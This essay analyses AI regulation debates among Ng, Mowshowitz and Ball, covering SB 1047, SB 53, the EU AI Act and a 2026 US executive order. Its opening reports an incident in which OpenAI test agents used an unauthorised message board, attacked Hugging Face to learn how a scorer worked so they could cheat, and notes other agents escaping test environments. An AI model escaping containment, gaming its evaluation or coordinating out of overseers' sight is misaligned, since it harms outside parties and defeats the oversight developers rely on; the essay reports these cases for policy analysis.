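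OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to a summary by Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's report.

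The agents were trying to do well on the test. Greenblatt writes that many of them looked for ways to cheat, and that their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. An internal OpenAI model produced most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 5%.

The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at one week of activity. Their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the full extent of the break-in. Readers commenting on LessWrong's copy of Greenblatt's summary objected that the investigators could not run the main model themselves. METR took no payment from OpenAI, and its numbers are the best available, but they do not explain why the models behaved as they did. The incident was not unique.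 According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

### Is an evaluation a use?

The incident is a problem for Ng's first premise if evaluating a model does not count as applying it. Ng's Senate statement suggests that it does not, because he classed a system still under test as technology. OpenAI's internal model, which nobody had turned into a product, fits that description well, yet it harmed another company.

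Ng could reply that OpenAI was using the model in the ordinary sense of the word. Its staff chose a task, gave the agents tools and let them run. The task was to hack software, though not Hugging Face's, so the agents did not start hacking entirely on their own. On this view the premise still holds, because the harm came from running the model for a purpose, not from the existence of its weights.

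But counting testing as a use would change Ng's position in practice. A use-based rule would have to cover developers' laboratories before there is a product or a customer. Ng proposed basing rules on the number of users, but that would not work for an internal test, which has almost none. And since developers test their models for many abilities, a rule that covered all risky tests would look much like a model-based rule.

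A defender of use-based rules might also say that the law should punish break-ins, whoever or whatever carries them out. That would give developers a reason to contain their agents better. But punishment comes only after the damage, so this approach has the same weakness against catastrophes as Ng's other examples of good regulation.

Mowshowitz's strongest claim goes well beyond this evidence. The agents had a task, tools and a way to reach outside systems, and they caused nothing close to an existential catastrophe. The incident supports the more modest argument that a developer can seriously harm outsiders just by running a capable model internally, even if nobody intends to.

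Lawmakers could avoid the question of what counts as a use by regulating the company. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends that a law on frontier AI cover large developers as organisations, much as American law already covers insurers and financial firms. Such a law could require a developer to manage the risks of its research, testing and products, so a regulator would not have to decide whether the agents in July were technology or an application.

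## Thresholds, liability and the cost of rules on developers

Even if a model can harm outsiders before anyone builds a product with it, duties on developers might apply to the wrong models or do more harm than they prevent. Ng thinks they would do both.

### Will the threshold catch ordinary models?

In his post on Biden's executive order, Ng (2023) complained that the White House had relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that presidents normally use in war or national emergencies. He also expected that as computing got cheaper, small companies without compliance departments would cross a threshold that only the largest laboratories could reach in 2023.

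If a training run costs C dollars now and the price of computation halves every h years, the same run will cost this much after t years:

C × 2^(−t/h)

If the price halved every two years, a $100 million run would cost about $3 million after ten years. This rate is only an illustration, but any steady fall in prices would eventually have the same effect.

In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz granted that a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would catch more and more systems. He thought this mattered little as long as developers only had to report. The developer of an obviously safe system could state how much computation it was using, name the data centre and say that it was running the industry's standard tests, and a language model could fill in the form.

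He also argued that better algorithms make a fixed amount of computation more dangerous over time. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a run of 10^26 operations five years from now would achieve what takes 32 times as much computation today. He therefore doubted that raising the threshold soon would be safe, and thought the government might have to lower it.

Mowshowitz's first answer works only if the law stays a reporting law, and Ng's post also warned that reporting duties get heavier. Mowshowitz agreed that this was the real danger, though he did not expect it to happen. His second answer assumes that defences do not improve. If software makers use each generation of models to fix their code, an ability that is dangerous one year may be fairly harmless five years later, and a rising threshold would make sense.

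The drafters of SB 1047 tried both approaches. According to *Guide to SB 1047*, they started with a threshold of 10^26 operations, then added models that performed as well as a run of that size would have in 2024. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the addition was meant to account for better algorithms. It made Ng's problem worse, because cheaper and cheaper models would have reached the 2024 standard. The drafters then dropped the addition and set the floor of $100 million. A California State Assembly analysis stressed that only new legislation could change that floor, but Mowshowitz mentions an informal survey in which only about a quarter of respondents were confident that officials could not lower it.

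The $100 million floor addressed Ng's worry about small companies. If prices halve every two years, $100 million will buy 32 times as much computation in ten years, so the law would have continued to cover only the most expensive training runs. But the floor made Mowshowitz's problem worse. At the two illustrative rates above, the cost of reproducing a given ability falls by a factor of about 180 in five years, from $100 million to roughly $550,000. The law would not have covered a developer who spent that little, however dangerous the result. Mowshowitz supported the bill even though he knew that some people thought it too weak for this reason.

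Ng's comparison with horsepower suggests that lawmakers should measure danger directly. Mowshowitz replied that under SB 1047 the amount of computation only determined who had to run tests, and that a developer whose tests found nothing dangerous had little more to do. This is a good answer to Ng, because an inspector can decide to look only at large motors without assuming that every large motor is dangerous. Mowshowitz also thought a law that applied only above a certain benchmark score would be easy to evade, because a developer can make a model fail almost any particular test.

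### Who answers for a fine-tuned copy?

Suppose a firm spends $150 million on computation to train a model, using more than 10^26 operations, and publishes the weights. A user spends $50,000 fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals, then has it attack a power grid, causing $500 million of damage.

Under a law that regulates only uses, the user is guilty of serious crimes and owes damages, but he almost certainly cannot pay $500 million. The firm has broken no rule, because publishing weights is not a regulated use. The victims could still sue the firm for negligence, unless lawmakers ruled that out. They would have to persuade a court that the firm owed them a duty of care and that the user's crime did not break the chain of causation. Mowshowitz thinks a careless developer would probably lose such a case. He may be too confident, since courts often refuse to hold a manufacturer responsible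 for a stranger's deliberate crime.

Under the final SB 1047, the user would be just as liable, but the state's Attorney General could also sue the firm. The text that the California Legislature passed would have raised four questions:

1. Does the harm count? Damage of $500 million counts if it comes from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The same loss from ordinary fraud would not count unless the model had acted with little human oversight or a court found the harm comparably grave.
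2. Did the model contribute materially? It must have carried out the attack or given precise instructions for it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere does not count.
3. Did the firm's release enable the harm? The fine-tuning was too cheap to give the user a developer's duties. The clause on fine-tuned copies has a gap for cheap modifications, but the Attorney General could argue that the original weights enabled the attack.
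4. Did the firm take reasonable care? The court would consider the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully staff followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the firm had investigated the risks.

The protocol had to explain how the firm's tests dealt with later modifications, including fine-tuning. A firm that had tested only the original model would therefore have a weak defence.

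The shutdown duty did not cover downloaded copies, and Mowshowitz described this limit as a special exemption for open models. The exemption would not have excused every decision to publish a model, because a court could still find it careless to release a dangerous one that nobody can recall.

If the firm lost, the civil penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, in this case $15 million. For a later violation the limit was 30%, or $45 million. These sums are small compared with the damage, but the firm might also have to pay for the damage itself, plus punitive damages. Until a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the Attorney General could not collect this penalty, only ask a court to order the firm to change course. Mowshowitz found it "rather scary" to leave serious fines until after a catastrophe.

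Small changes to the example change who is responsible:

| Change to the example | Use-only law | Final SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm tested fine-tuned copies carefully and found little added danger | The user | Probably only the user |
| The firm never tested fine-tuned copies | The user | The user and probably the firm |
| The model only repeated instructions that anyone could find online | The user | The user |
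| The user spent $30 million and 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning | The user | The user, who now also has a developer's duties |

In his June 2024 letter *Blenders Versus Bombs*, about an earlier draft of the bill, Ng argued that no developer could ensure that nobody would ever use its model to cause $500 million of damage. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, amendments later removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the perjury clause that Ng criticised in another letter. The final text, which did not require developers to guarantee anything, passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

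Part of Ng's objection still applies to it. If tests show that fine-tuned copies are dangerous, the only careful choice may be to keep the weights private. Mowshowitz accepts this and thinks a company that cannot publish a model without negligence needs a different business plan. For Ng, keeping the weights private would also mean losing all the good uses of the model. Which of them is right depends on how dangerous the model is, and the bill would have left the developer, and later a court, to judge that.

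### Ball's rebuttal

Mowshowitz accused Dean Ball of reading the first version of SB 1047 as if officials would enforce every word. Ball (2024) replied early that year, in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, that he knew no other practical way to read a proposed law. He wrote that American regulators had enforced the rules on nuclear power to the letter, and that federal agencies had spent two decades stretching their powers as far as they could.

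Ball conceded that officials do not enforce every law literally, but this did little to reassure him. Courts narrow a badly written law through litigation, which is slow and expensive enough to bankrupt a young company before it wins. And if enforcement is discretionary, whoever decides when to enforce the law will probably face political pressure. He pointed out that Mowshowitz shares his view of regulation when it comes to housing or nuclear power.

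Ball also worried about companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Mowshowitz had said that only firms such as Meta and Mistral might soon have to worry about the bill. Ball replied that Mistral was a French start-up less than a year old, probably with fewer than 50 employees, and that the law should encourage such challengers. He added that the freedom to fine-tune open models would be worth little if the bill made it impractical to publish the originals.

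Ball supported some rules on models, and had recently called for reporting requirements for frontier models and safety standards for models in particular industries. He objected to heavy duties before training and to the threat of perjury charges against developers whose safety assurances proved wrong, though he doubted a court would treat an honest mistake as perjury.

The later amendments addressed several of these points, and the $100 million threshold would have protected most start-ups. The Frontier Model Division was gone, and although a nine-member Board of Frontier Models remained, its safety guidance was not binding. Mowshowitz concluded that the fear of an expanding regulator was largely out of date, though he acknowledged that some risk always remains.

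Ball's point about litigation still applied after the amendments. Judges and juries decide what "reasonable care" means, and an ambitious Attorney General could have used the clause on other harms of "comparable severity" as grounds to sue. Mowshowitz defends the standard as a familiar one that balances costs against benefits. He thinks the alternatives are worse: liability for any harm at all, a government checklist, or official approval before release. But courts have little experience applying reasonable care to AI models, so the first few cases could be expensive even for a careful developer.

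Mowshowitz expected the direct costs to be small. He cited a prediction market he had set up, which gave an 81% chance that a developer could get the yearly audit for less than $500,000. Two audits at that price would equal 1% of the computing cost of the cheapest model the bill covered. The market had few traders, so this is weak evidence. The audit price also leaves out lawsuits and delayed releases.

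### Would rules on uses cost less?

Mowshowitz argues that use-based rules slow AI more than a bill like SB 1047 would, citing the European Union's AI Act. A rule on training the largest models affects a handful of companies, while a rule on uses can reach every hospital, bank and employer that adopts AI. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024), he predicted a growing list of things that businesses must prevent their systems from doing, often with no allowance for reasonable effort. He expected lawmakers to add to the list whenever someone used an open model to break a rule.

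Like Mowshowitz, Ball feared that detailed rules on AI uses would multiply, although he had opposed SB 1047. He pointed to an order by Governor Gavin Newsom that makes would-be state contractors document all their uses of generative AI. Neither Ball nor Mowshowitz measured the total cost of regulating uses or regulating models. Ng could answer that the rules he favors, such as the ban on fake reviews, are narrow and don't affect most users. But he also supports standards for medical devices, lending software and self-driving cars, and those need the kind of detailed rules that Mowshowitz and Ball fear.

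### Newsom's veto

Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill resemble Ng's argument. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of large systems. He also thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law about large ones could give the public a false sense of security.

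Newsom did not share Ng's view of catastrophic risk. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and "proactive guardrails".

Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's explanation for the veto. Newsom had earlier worried about the bill's chilling effect on small developers, but now he was rejecting it partly because it did not cover them. Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. He suspected the real reason was lobbying or presidential ambition, though he had no direct evidence of either. Ball thought at least part of the veto message was sincere.

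Mowshowitz replied to the argument about deployment that the bill restricted only the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, not their functions, and that people can quickly put a general model to any use they like. This is persuasive for catastrophic misuse, because a model that answers customers' questions for one company might help an attacker elsewhere, so its intended use is a poor guide to the danger. Where a model is deployed matters much more for faulty medical advice or unfair lending, but SB 1047 was not about those harms.

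Newsom had a better point about specialised models. Biden's order had set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and SB 1047 had no equivalent. But the bill could have included one and still regulated models.

AB 2013, one of the other laws Newsom signed, also regulates developers rather than particular uses. It requires them to publish a summary of their training data before they offer a generative AI system to Californians. It has no minimum size, and Mowshowitz assumed that it would mostly cover fine-tuned versions too. It therefore covers small open-source developers whom SB 1047 would not have covered.

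Mowshowitz looked at share prices to test whether the bill had threatened the industry. On 17 September 2024, after comments by Newsom, the odds of the bill becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on the betting site Polymarket. Technology shares hardly moved then or after the veto, which suggests that investors did not expect the bill to have much effect on Nvidia or Google. Share prices provide little evidence about the effect on open-source projects and start-ups, Ng's main concern, most of which have no publicly traded shares.

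### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to study frontier models. Senator Wiener then wrote a new bill, SB 53. A California State Senate press release described it as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

SB 53 is a model-based law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The law applies whether or not anyone deploys the model in a high-risk setting, a factor Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring.

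SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 did. It doesn't mandate audits or a shutdown capability, and it doesn't ban unreasonably dangerous releases. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The amendments also kept risk assessments of internally used models out of public view, though developers must send the state confidential summaries. Anthropic supported the bill.

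Under SB 53, the firm in the power grid example could owe up to $1 million per violation if it had ignored its own safety framework and had enough revenue for the law's main duties to apply. The law would not make the firm pay for the damage, so the victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. The revenue test protects small companies, as Ng wanted, and the public learns more about what developers do. But the law gives developers much less financial reason to keep a dangerous model private.

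### The EU's powers and its research exemption

The European Union's AI Act regulates both uses and models. It has detailed rules for uses such as hiring and lending, and separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. The heaviest duties for providers apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act is therefore an imperfect example of the use-based regulation that Mowshowitz warns about.

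Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, according to The Next Web (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, far more than the maximum penalty for violating SB 53.

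The Commission may soon have to decide whether these powers extend to a developer's own tests. By October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

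The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, much like Ng's distinction between technology under test and a product. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test which reaches another company's computers is no longer confined to a laboratory, while the companies could reply that they never intended to test their agents there. If the companies are right, even a law with duties for model providers would not cover the kind of harm that happened in July.

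### The US executive order of June 2026

The classified threshold in Trump's order depends on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to preview a model. Trump called off the signing because he thought that draft was too burdensome, then signed a version with 30 days. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

A test of capability avoids Ng's objection to judging models by the computation used to train them. Mowshowitz objected in 2024 that benchmarks can be gamed, and keeping the test secret makes that harder. But developers may not know in advance whether the government will want to see a model, and a test of the finished model comes too late to influence how they train it.

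Ball called the order a small-to-medium mistake. He thought it prepared the way for a licensing system and that secrecy would leave researchers unsure whether the rules applied to their work. He also doubted that intelligence agencies could make a model much safer in 30 days. He guessed that officials had classified the process to hide their failure to find a better threshold than 10^26 operations.

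Mowshowitz agreed that the framework was voluntary in name only, because no leading laboratory could realistically refuse the president. He disliked the central role of the National Security Agency and wanted the government's civilian AI testing centre to run the process. He also feared that officials would use the preview to favour some companies over others. The order left out biological weapons, the theft of model weights and the risks of models that developers use internally. He still preferred the order to nothing, and blamed its faults partly on the defeat of bills such as SB 1047, whose drafters had debated the safeguards against government abuse clause by clause.

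Ng had accepted the order as a compromise. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, he worried that lobbyists would use the new risk to push for excessive rules. He advised governments to slow down if they doubted their own technical judgement.

Ball and Mowshowitz would both rather have a law passed by Congress. Ball thinks the development of frontier models is plainly interstate commerce and wants a federal law that overrides the states' rules. Mowshowitz worries that an executive order leaves too much to one person, and that whoever becomes president in 2029 could use the same framework very differently.
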